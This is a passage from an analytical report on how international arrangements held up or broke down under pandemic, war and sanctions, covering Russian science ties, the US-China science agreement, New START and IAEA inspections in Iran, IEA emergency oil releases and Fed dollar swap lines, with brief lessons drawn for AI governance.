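China did not replace the lost Western links, however. It became Russia's largest research partner in 2023 mainly because Russia's collaboration with Germany and the United States had fallen faster. Russia and China published 3,280 joint papers that year, compared with 3,538 in 2022, according to Science|Business' *China becomes Russia's biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties*. Late additions to the database would probably add a few hundred to the 2023 figure.

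Analysts at the Institute for Scientific Information, which compiles publication data, concluded that Russian research was becoming isolated (Times Higher Education, *Russian research ‘increasingly isolated’ amid Ukraine war*). Other researchers replied that this was true only in fields closely related to security policy (Times Higher Education, *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*). The disagreement is partly over whether to measure the number of papers written with foreigners or their share of all Russian papers, because Russia's total output of international journal articles also fell sharply after 2022. If a country publishes 100 papers, 25 of them with foreigners, and later publishes 80, 20 of them with foreigners, joint papers have fallen by a fifth but their share is still 25%. The number measures how much joint research gets done, while the share is better evidence of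 whether foreigners are avoiding Russian colleagues.

Results also differ by field. Hladchenko (2026), in *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010–2024*, examined papers from nine western EU countries, counting only papers cited at least once. In physics and astronomy, the share written with researchers in Russia and at least one other foreign country fell, coinciding with the EU's suspension of Russian public bodies from its research programme in 2022. In medicine, the share written with researchers in Russia rose. Physics is more affected by decisions like the suspension because it depends on large shared facilities that governments control.

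Some of the fall in physics may come from a change in how papers list institutes. In spring 2023, the CERN experiments stopped listing Russian institutes in their publications, but scientists from those institutes continued to work there until late 2024. A database that identifies countries from institutional addresses would miss some of that work. Counts of papers published soon after the invasion can instead overstate continuing collaboration, because many reported research that began before it.

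Russia's scientific collaboration varies widely across EU countries. *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (2026) compared actual collaboration with the amount expected from each country's total output, so a value of 1 means the two are equal. In OpenAlex data, the value for papers by researchers from Russia and one country that joined the EU before 2004 remained below 1 and was declining. For the 13 countries that joined from 2004 onwards, it rose to about 2. Neither trend reversed after 2022.

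Russian participation fell faster at conferences than in journals. Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023) counted 1,023 Russian conference papers in 2022 and 106 in the part of 2023 for which it had data. Sanctions and visa problems made travel and payment difficult. Russian universities also had less reason to send people because a government funding programme had stopped rewarding conference papers. With fewer chances to meet, Russian and foreign researchers will probably start fewer joint projects.

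### The arguments over cutting ties

Supporters of ending cooperation argue that Russian scientific institutions are part of a state at war, and that many of their leaders publicly endorsed the invasion. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist at CERN, told *Physics Today* that the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) works with at least 78 Russian institutes sanctioned for acquiring or trying to acquire supplies for the military. Joint research could give these institutes useful skills or equipment. *Science vs Propaganda* (2024) adds that Russia uses international journals and databases to present occupied Ukrainian territory as its own, and calls for stronger sanctions.

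Opponents reply that a ban punishes individuals for their government's actions. *A Science4Peace initiative* (Ali, Barone and colleagues, 2024), written by a group of mostly European physicists, argues that fundamental science is international by nature and that cooperation through CERN and JINR can serve peace. CERN did not exclude Soviet scientists during the Cold War. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) identifies only one earlier exclusion, of Serbia and Montenegro in 1993, which followed a binding UN Security Council decision. Sasha Glazov, a physicist from Dubna who works in Hamburg, fears that young Russians without access to CERN will turn to China or to military work.

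Neither supporters nor opponents of cutting scientific ties with Russia have much evidence about the effect on the war. Russia invaded despite more than fifty years of cooperation with CERN, and the war continued after that cooperation ended. Gerson Sher, who spent decades running American scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union and Russia, supports cooperation in general but thinks this case differs from the Cold War because it is "a hot war". He expects relationships to resume when the fighting ends.

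The case for keeping ties is strongest where breaking them would endanger people who had no part in the dispute. Losing track of a virus or an air leak can do that, whereas delaying a particle-physics experiment mostly harms the scientists involved. A government could reasonably stop joint research that helps an opponent's army and still exchange safety warnings, provided the warnings do not reveal useful military technology.

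### The US-China science agreement

Relations between the United States and China deteriorated more slowly, without a single event like the invasion. The two governments signed an agreement on science and technology in January 1979, weeks after establishing diplomatic relations, and usually renewed it every five years. It gave their agencies a framework for joint work on health, farming, weather and other subjects. An early project, a large trial in China, found that folic acid taken around the start of pregnancy greatly reduced serious birth defects of the brain and spine.

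By the 2020s, critics in Congress argued that the agreement helped China acquire technology with military uses. American officials also complained that China restricted access to data and that its laws put visiting researchers at risk. Supporters replied that ending the agreement would cut the United States off from a leading scientific power without stopping China's progress. When it came up for renewal in August 2023, the two governments extended it for only six months, then for another six. It lapsed in August 2024 while negotiations continued.

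On December 13, 2024, they renewed it for five years from its expiry in August. The new version covers only basic research between government bodies and adds rules on researchers' safety, sharing data and settling disputes. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI.

The short extensions kept the agreement in force while the two sides negotiated, but they could not maintain the level of joint work. The two countries' scientific collaboration with each other, relative to their collaboration with others, had already peaked in 2016, when the old agreement was fully in effect. Universities and companies do not need the agreement to work together, but researchers may avoid joint projects if they fear investigation at home or visa trouble. Because the renewed agreement excludes AI, the two governments need a separate basis for any joint work on AI safety.

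## Arms inspections in a pandemic and in war

Arms control agreements often depend on inspectors visiting the other side's bases, and either a pandemic or a war can stop those visits. The United States and Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, withdrew its inspectors from Iran after Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites there in June 2025. It has since inspected only undamaged sites.

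### How New START worked

The treaty took effect in February 2011. From February 2018, each side could deploy no more than 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. Each could have no more than 800 bombers and missile launchers in total, including those not in use.

Each side could carry out 18 on-site inspections a year, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were at sites that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

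Ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose that inspectors chose at random and the hosts had no time to remove extra warheads. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, a year of inspections would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of exposing at least one false declaration. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 10%. Inspections could therefore deter widespread cheating but could not rule out a small excess.

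The treaty's other checks did not require travel. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes most of them. Twice a year, each side reported its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. Between those reports, it notified the other side when a weapon moved or changed status, such as when a missile went into storage. Officials from both countries had to meet in a joint commission at least twice a year, unless they agreed otherwise. The two sides also exchanged some telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring satellites.

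### Which parts lasted longest

Both governments agreed to the 2020 pause in inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. They kept exchanging data and notifications during the pandemic. In early 2021, Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years, although inspections had been on hold for almost a year.

In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia blocked the return of US inspectors, and in November it postponed a meeting of the joint commission (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024)). On February 28, 2023, it formally suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications. Putin said Russia would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks.

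The United States called the suspension legally invalid but withheld its own data from March 2023 and its notifications from June. This denied Russia information about US forces without restoring any information about Russian forces. Such retaliation can make it harder for each side to tell whether the other is still keeping the limits.

| Part of the arrangement | When it stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
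| On-site inspections | March 2020 | Joint pause for COVID-19; Russia refused to resume in August 2022 |
| Joint commission | Last met in October 2021 | Russia postponed the November 2022 session and refused later ones |
| Russian data and notifications | February 2023 | Russia suspended participation |
| US data and notifications | March and June 2023 | US retaliation |
| Limits on warheads, missiles and bombers | February 2026 | Treaty expired |
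| Notices of missile launches | Still operating in November 2025 | Separate agreement from 1988 |

Inspections stopped because of the pandemic, but that doesn't explain why they never restarted. When Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, it was fighting a war in which the United States was arming the other side. The pause also made refusal easier. Because both governments had agreed to stop, restarting required Russia's cooperation, and Russia could keep inspections on hold without expelling any inspectors. The United States did not formally accuse Russia of violating the treaty until January 2023, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). If the two governments had set a restart date in 2020, Russia could still have refused, but its refusal would have been an open breach from that date.

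The limits on weapons outlasted the inspections, the commission meetings and the exchange of data and notifications. Only one of the treaty's checks, the ban on interfering with satellites, formally lasted as long as the limits. Russia said repeatedly that it would keep to the limits despite suspending the treaty. The State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above them in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of that year and may at times have exceeded it by a small number. In December 2024, Russia reaffirmed its promise but declined to discuss the US concerns.

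### What remains in force in late 2026

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, without verification. The offer was meant to leave time to negotiate a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but he did not accept it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, ending more than fifty years of negotiated limits. Trump said he wanted a new agreement instead, and his officials called for talks that would include China.

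The two governments may have come close to informally extending the limits. On the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that negotiators had discussed continuing to observe them, although neither president had approved this. Twelve days later, a senior State Department official denied that there was any "gentlemen's agreement" (RFE/RL's *New START*). Either country can now exceed the old limits without breaking an agreement with the other.

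New START's expiry also ended its ban on interfering with the other side's satellites, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* had warned. Each country now watches the other's weapons mainly by satellite, so losing that protection could matter more than losing inspections that had already stopped.

Launch notices have a different legal basis. A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each side to warn the other before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reported in November 2025 that both sides were still sending these notices, almost three years after Russia had stopped its New START notifications. The 1988 agreement did not expire with New START in February 2026, and neither government is known to have withdrawn from it, but there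 is little public evidence on whether notices have continued since then. On the day New START expired, a Russian military analyst told the state news agency TASS that continuing the notices was essential (TASS, *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*).

Launch notices have lasted because, like a hotline, they reduce the danger that one side will mistake an accident or a test for an attack. A country that failed to announce a test would put itself at risk as well as its opponent. The notices also reveal little, because the other side's early-warning systems would probably detect the launch anyway. Counting the warheads on a particular missile reveals much more and mainly benefits the country doing the counting.

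### Inspections in Iran before and after the strikes

Iran has been under IAEA safeguards, a system of reports and inspections covering its nuclear material, since 1974. Inspectors' access had worsened before the bombing. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped keeping its commitments. In February 2021, Iran ended the broader access it had allowed under an additional protocol. The IAEA also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

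Inspectors still regularly visited the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, as the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board in November 2024 (IAEA 2024). These visits let them keep track of the uranium there, even though they could not tell how many centrifuges Iran was building elsewhere.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the agency cancelled the visit. Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi the same day that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any material it moved.

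The IAEA's inspectors left Iran before Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency stopped its checks for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors. On July 2, Iran's president signed the law suspending cooperation. The law allowed cooperation to resume only after Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

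The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran argued in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August 2025, less than eleven weeks after the first strikes. In September, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the damaged ones. The IAEA carried out ten inspections at Bushehr and in Tehran in October and November. On November 20, its board demanded regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

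According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by February 27, 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged nuclear site at least once since the strikes, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. They had not visited any of the damaged sites.

### Inspections during the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and the IAEA stopped inspections once more. Over the following weeks, it used commercial satellite images to identify damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Iran told the agency about attacks on several sites, including Natanz and Bushehr, but gave no information about the status of any declared nuclear site except Bushehr.

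According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors returned to Bushehr from June 1 to 3 and again in September. The plant's fuel is Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%. Checking it is useful but does not address the main concern, the uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons.

The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material when the bombing began in June 2025. Grossi has said it could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of it for a year and a half (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

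The IAEA also does not know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the bombing targets, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency had to keep its findings confidential (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026)). The concern has some basis, because an attacker could use a list of surviving equipment and its location to choose targets. A host country may therefore see inspections as a threat,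 even if they are designed to reassure other countries.

Western governments reply that the danger no longer justifies keeping inspectors out. In September, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, cited the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevented access to the damaged sites. The United States bombed some of those sites and is hardly a neutral judge of safety in Iran, but the IAEA itself has repeatedly said it is ready to return at short notice.

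The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted no and can veto any action by the Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls a response unlikely. After a similar report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some nuclear work and later imposed sanctions.

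### What remote checks can and cannot see

Satellites can still monitor a country that has shut out inspectors. Analysts can use the images to count missile silos, submarines in port, bombers at air bases and mobile launchers in their garrisons. Morić and Korda argue that a country could hardly hide the construction of many new silos. Modern radar satellites work at night and through cloud.

The number of warheads inside a missile is much harder to determine from orbit. US intelligence could estimate that Russia was near the limit in 2024, but could not tell whether it had gone slightly over. The State Department did not think restoring inspections and data exchanges would have removed all doubt. But they would have given the US a declared number to compare with other evidence, and a chance to catch a false declaration.

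Iran presents a harder problem because its uranium is in containers that people can move by vehicle and store underground. In early 2026, the IAEA saw images of regular traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and of activity at the damaged plants at Natanz and Fordow. It could not tell from the images what anyone was doing there.

Automatic instruments need more access than satellites but less than inspectors. A camera can record a storeroom when no inspector is present, and a seal can show whether somebody has opened a container. But the host has to allow the equipment, and inspectors have to return to maintain it and check the seals. The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of where material is. If the record breaks, the agency has to find and measure the stockpile again, because material may have moved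 during the gap.

Morić and Korda propose that countries cooperate to make satellite monitoring more useful. A country could open its silo doors when a satellite passes overhead, or uncover the top of a missile so that the other side could count the warheads. The images would show the largest number of warheads the missile could be carrying, but not whether any were decoys. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter military bases. The host would still have to cooperate, so a government could stop opening the doors as easily as Russia stopped sending data.

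UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that governments could voluntarily demonstrate their restraint with open data and widely available monitoring tools, even without a treaty. This might help a government that wants others to believe it, but it offers little help with one that benefits from keeping others uncertain.

### Whether inspections fail or only reflect politics

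These cases may show that inspections fail when other countries need them most. The IAEA lost track of Iran's most dangerous uranium in the same month that Iran gained a stronger motive to hide it. Grossi called the halt to inspections after the bombing inevitable (IAEA (2025)). No agency can responsibly send staff into a site under attack, whatever the host government wants.

Another interpretation is that inspections mainly reflect the political relationship between the countries involved. New START is good evidence for this, because Russia also stopped sending data, which it could have kept sending during a pandemic or a war without anyone travelling. Russian officials refused to separate arms control from other disputes. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in 2023 that Moscow could not discuss arms control "in the mode of so-called compartmentalization". China similarly suspended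 nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

Governments have also used verification as a political tool in calmer times. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* describes how states have often demanded impossible checks to delay or end arms control negotiations. Iran's conduct is also partly consistent with political motives. It reduced access in 2021, when nobody was bombing its nuclear sites, and has since admitted inspectors to Bushehr while keeping them away from the damaged plants. The pandemic had not prevented contact either. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi told his board, which was meeting online because of COVID-19, that he had just returned from negotiations in Tehran.

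The evidence best fits a combination of the two explanations. An emergency can stop inspections even when both sides want them, but politics largely determines whether they resume. A temporary halt is therefore more dangerous than it looks, because relations may get worse before it ends.

Some checks depend less on politics, however, because they need less cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting missile launchers and bombers, in 1979. The US Senate never ratified it because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both countries observed its provisions until 1986. They checked compliance with satellites and other intelligence rather than on-site inspections. This worked because the treaty limited large objects that each side could see from outside. A limit on warheads restricts the danger more directly, but it is harder to check without inspectors.

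Wasil and colleagues studied New START and the IAEA for lessons about AI, and concluded that any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification. New START's limits roughly held through 2024 without inspections, but they had unusual advantages. Both countries had planned their future forces around the limits, and a large breach would have been slow and fairly visible. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that adding warheads across the US submarine fleet would take many months, and that reloading 50 empty missile silos would take several years. Limits on things a government can change quickly and out of sight, such as where it stores a few hundred kilograms of uranium or what software runs in a data centre, would lack that protection.

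## Emergency oil stocks and central bank dollar loans

COVAX had to raise money and sign contracts after the pandemic had begun. Two older arrangements prepare for emergencies in advance. The International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of 32 mostly rich countries, has its members store oil and coordinates its release. Central banks set up swap lines, which let foreign central banks borrow dollars at short notice from the US Federal Reserve (the Fed). Swap lines sent hundreds of billions of dollars abroad in 2008 and 2020. In 2026, IEA members agreed on a record oil release within two weeks of the start of the war with Iran, but at least three also limited fuel exports.

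### The oil-sharing rules

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands, which had supported Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. Importing countries bid against each other for the remaining oil, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Britain and France declined to share oil openly with the Dutch because they feared losing their own supplies.

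Importing countries founded the IEA in November 1974 to avoid a repeat. Each member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports. Under the founding treaty, if the members' combined supply falls by at least 7% of normal consumption, each must cut consumption by 7%, draw on its stocks and share the remaining oil. A single member that loses more than 7% of its supply can also ask the others for help.

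Suppose two countries each import and consume 10 million barrels a day, and an embargo cuts country A's imports by 2 million. Under the rules, each country may now consume 9.3 million, or 18.6 million together. Only 18 million are arriving, so each draws 0.3 million a day from its stocks and is entitled to 9 million of the incoming oil. Country B therefore passes 1 million barrels a day to country A, which leaves both with the same shortage even though the embargo targeted only country A.

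The treaty also makes sharing the default. Once the agency's staff find that the loss has reached 7%, or soon will, governments have a few days to review the finding. Sharing then goes ahead unless a special majority votes against it, so a few reluctant members cannot block it by stalling.

### Why the trigger failed in 1979

The Iranian revolution removed several million barrels a day from the market in early 1979. Saudi Arabia and other producers replaced part of the loss, and the IEA members' overall shortfall stayed below the 7% trigger. But companies and governments bought extra oil in case the shortage got worse, and the price more than doubled. This panic buying caused most of the harm, and the trigger didn't account for it because it was based on lost supply.

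In March 1979, IEA members promised to cut their oil demand by about 5%, but many fell short. In May, the United States began subsidising heating oil imports by $5 a barrel, which angered European governments because it drew cargoes away from them. Sweden asked for help, citing a large shortfall of its own, but the agency did not activate oil sharing.

A numerical threshold for AI incidents could fail in a similar way. For example, it might count the computers affected when most of the damage came from banks and hospitals disconnecting their systems out of fear.

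### Coordinated releases

In 1984, members adopted a looser procedure that they can use without waiting for a 7% loss. The agency's Governing Board, on which all members sit, agrees on a total, and each government decides how to provide its part. Governments mostly sell the oil to companies rather than send it to a particular country. This still helps other importers, because a refinery in Japan that buys from the national reserve leaves a tanker's cargo for another buyer.

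Coordination matters because a release lowers the world price for everyone, but only the seller's stocks shrink. Each government would therefore prefer others to release oil first.

| Year | Cause | Size of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | Plan for 2.5 million barrels a day, including savings in consumption |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
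| 2022 (two releases) | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 182.7 million barrels |
| 2026 | War with Iran | 400 million barrels pledged, later 426 million |

The effect of these releases on prices is hard to measure. In January 1991, oil prices fell by about a third in one day after the agency activated its plan, but the first air strikes on Iraq also appeared to succeed that day. The agency acted four days after Katrina reached the US Gulf coast but took about four months to respond to the loss of Libyan oil.

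### The 2026 release

In 2025, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. After the war began on February 28, 2026, exports through the strait fell to less than 10% of their earlier level, according to the IEA (2026). The agency's executive director, Fatih Birol, called an extraordinary meeting for March 10, and the next day all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels. The previous record release, in 2022, was 182.7 million barrels, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

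Members in Asia and Oceania made their stocks available immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas planned to start at the end of March, according to an IEA update. Pledges soon reached 426 million barrels. The United States pledged 172.2 million and Japan 79.8 million, together 59% of the total, according to the IEA's list of contributions. Canada and Mexico promised extra production instead of stocks. Slovakia and Switzerland are not on the list.

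The record 400 million barrels equaled only 20 days of normal traffic through the strait, and the oil reached the market slowly. Members had released about 325 million barrels by October 7, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026), an average of roughly 1.5 million a day since the March decision. They still had about 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks.

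Much of the reserve was also in the wrong form, because about 70% of the pledged oil was crude and by autumn the worst shortage was of diesel. In September, the Middle East exported 1.9 million barrels a day of refined products, down from 4.7 million before the war (Schuler (2026), in *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*). Crude shipments had risen well above their wartime low, although total oil flows through the strait were still only a little over half their 2025 level. A country without spare refineries cannot quickly turn stored crude into diesel. European members hold more of their stocks as finished fuel, which made them important to the next decision.

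In late September, President Trump repeatedly said he might ban US diesel exports, which Europe had come to depend on, unless other countries released more fuel. On October 2, the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel over four months. Its members also promised not to restrict energy exports to each other, and Trump dropped the threat. Analysts at the consultancy Energy Aspects called the deal "a political statement rather than a specific and binding commitment", according to The Straits Times' *G-7 countries agree on release of diesel and oil stocks* (2026).

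The IEA's Governing Board then agreed to speed up the remaining releases, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel. The volume was again about 100 million barrels, and some governments doubted that it was new oil (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). Schuler reports that members had already promised most of it. But some countries went beyond their March pledges, so the total will exceed 400 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

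A stockpile also offers less protection the longer a crisis lasts. By May, oil inventories in OECD countries were at their lowest since 1990 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Oil stocks of OECD countries fall to lowest level since 1990*). *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) describes a US government watchdog's warning that the American reserve is ageing and shrinking and has no target size.

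### Fuel export limits during the release

Hungary banned exports of crude oil, petrol and diesel from March 10, according to Global Trade Alert's *Hungary*. The next day it joined the unanimous vote for the release, to which it pledged 6.1 million barrels. Slovakia restricted diesel exports for 30 days from March 18. Both countries applied their limits to other EU members too, and so did Romania, a candidate to join the IEA (Angeles and Risse (2026), in *GTA Monthly Roundup*).

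South Korea's limits were milder at first. From March 13, it capped exports of petrol, diesel and kerosene at their 2025 levels. Traders expected refiners to honour long-term contracts but offer few extra cargoes, according to Argus' *South Korea caps fuel exports to safeguard supply* (2026). Later that month, South Korea banned exports of naphtha, an oil product used to make plastics (The Standard's *South Korea enforces naphtha export ban amid Middle East supply disruptions*).

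Countries outside the IEA imposed the largest export restrictions. In March, China told its main refiners to stop exporting petrol and diesel and to cancel existing contracts. Reports differ on whether the order covered jet fuel. China had supplied about half of the jet fuel used by the Philippines and Bangladesh in 2024 and about a third of Australia's in 2025 (Hydrocarbon Processing's *China's fuel export ban to further tighten Asia supply*, 2026). Australia is an IEA member, but ExxonMobil still had to charter ships to bring petrol there from the US Gulf coast. Thailand banned most refined fuel exports, while India taxed diesel and jet fuel exports (OPIS's *FACTBOX*).

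Counts of the new barriers depend on what they include. *Chokepoint* (Angeles and Sancho, 2026) found 48 across 18 jurisdictions by June 18, on fertiliser, food and steel as well as energy. *Export restrictions don't solve scarcity; they redistribute it* (Heerman and Wessel, 2026) counted 26 restrictions on energy and farm goods by 13 countries. Far fewer governments restricted exports than in the 2020 scramble for medical supplies, although fewer countries have fuel to export than had medical supplies.

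A government with oil stocks at home may be less tempted to ban exports, since it can cover a shortage without a ban. Most IEA members did not ban fuel exports, which fits this idea. But China also had very large reserves and banned exports anyway, partly because a ban preserves reserves that the government might need later.

The March announcement contained no promise to keep fuel exports open. In April, Birol complained that several countries, which he did not name, were holding on to stocks and restricting exports, according to RTÉ's *IMF, World Bank, IEA urge countries to stop hoarding energy supplies*. But later in the crisis, Singapore and New Zealand signed an agreement giving up the right to use the WTO exception that covered most of the 2020 mask bans for trade in essential goods between them.

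### How a swap line works

Many banks outside the United States lend in dollars and fund these loans by borrowing dollars for a few days or weeks at a time. In a panic, their lenders refuse to renew the short-term loans. The European Central Bank (ECB) can create euros to rescue a bank in Frankfurt, but not dollars.

Suppose that one euro is worth $1.25 and the ECB wants $10 billion for 84 days.

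1. The Fed credits the ECB with $10 billion, and the ECB credits the Fed with €8 billion.
2. The ECB lends the dollars to European banks, which hand over securities as collateral.
3. After 84 days, the banks repay the ECB with interest.
4. The ECB returns the $10 billion to the Fed and the Fed returns the €8 billion. The ECB also pays interest, which at 1% a year would come to about $23 million.

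The two central banks agree at the start on the exchange rate for the last step, so the Fed gets its full $10 billion back even if the euro has fallen to $1.10 by then. If a European bank fails, the ECB takes the loss. The Fed would lose money only if the ECB refused to pay, and even then the Fed would keep euros worth $8.8 billion.

The Fed creates the dollars it lends abroad in this way, so the loans do not leave less for Americans, whereas sending oil abroad does. This makes dollars much easier to share than oil or vaccines, although the Fed still has to consider inflation and the risk of default.

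### The dollar shortages of 2008 and 2020

The Fed opened lines to the ECB and the Swiss National Bank in December 2007, with limits of $20 billion and $4 billion. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Fed added more lines, reaching 14 foreign central banks by the end of October. It also removed the limits for the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Japan and Switzerland. Outstanding loans peaked at about $580 billion in December 2008. The borrowers repaid everything, and the Fed closed the lines in February 2010.

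The Fed had to reopen some of them three months later, when Greece's debt crisis frightened lenders again. In October 2013, it made its lines with the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland permanent.

These standing lines were already in place when investors panicked over COVID-19. On March 15, 2020, the six central banks cut the price of the loans, and within days European and Japanese banks were borrowing heavily. On March 19, the Fed opened temporary lines to nine more central banks, all of which had had lines in 2008. Borrowing peaked at about $450 billion in late May, then fell as private lenders returned, because swap-line loans cost more than private ones in normal times.

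### What let them act quickly

IEA members had bought and stored their oil years earlier. The Fed did not need to store dollars, but the contracts for its standing lines already set the terms, accounts and method of repayment. With either kind of preparation, as with the contracts under the 2011 flu framework, governments don't have to negotiate in the middle of a crisis. Preparation can also calm a crisis before anyone uses the oil or dollars. Heerman and Wessel point out that countries that trust the swap lines need smaller dollar reserves of their own.

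Stockpiles are expensive, however, and look wasteful in years without an emergency. A shared reserve of computing power for AI emergencies would have the same problem. Chips lose value much faster than oil, and a government would constantly be tempted to use idle ones for something else.

Practice helped as well. The IEA runs regular exercises in which officials respond to a simulated disruption, and it reviews each member's preparations every few years. Central banks test their swap lines with small transactions. Such tests reveal mundane but serious faults, such as an official who lacks the authority to approve a payment.

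Both systems also have expert staff who work on the problem all the time. The IEA's staff track supplies, so the March meeting could start from a common estimate of the loss. The Fed can lend through its swap lines without a vote in Congress. The IEA is slower when its members have to decide something new. Birol said in April that any further release would need time for consultation among all 32 members, Argus reported. By mid-October, they had mainly accelerated the earlier release.

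Self-interest probably explains most of the Fed's willingness to lend dollars abroad. Foreign banks that cannot borrow dollars sell American assets and stop lending to American companies, so a dollar shortage in Frankfurt soon raises interest rates in the United States. The Fed also takes little risk in lending to the ECB. Self-interest gives IEA members a weaker reason to release oil, since each would rather leave the selling to the others.

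### Clubs that leave most countries out

Only OECD countries can join the IEA, which excludes most of the world. China, the largest oil importer, and India are only associates, without members' votes or duties. Poorer importers still gain when a release lowers the world price, but they have no claim on the stocks if they run out of fuel. During the 2026 shortage, the Philippines put government offices on a four-day week.

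The swap lines are more exclusive, because a country outside the system gets no dollars from them. China, India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey had no line with the Fed in either 2008 or 2020. Iceland asked for one in 2008, shortly before its banks collapsed, and the Fed refused. Fed officials favoured economies that were large enough to affect the United States and run well enough to repay. These tests are reasonable for a lender, but they exclude many of the countries that need dollars most. In April 2020, the Fed also began lending dollars to other central banks against US government bonds, which helps only countries that already own them.

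These arrangements may work partly because they are exclusive. Heerman and Wessel expect promises to keep supplies flowing to hold best between governments that already have close security ties. If so, the United States and China could copy every IEA procedure and still not get the same result. But Hungary and Slovakia restricted fuel sales to their EU neighbours despite being allied with them, so trust between governments is not sufficient either.

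### Dependence on Washington

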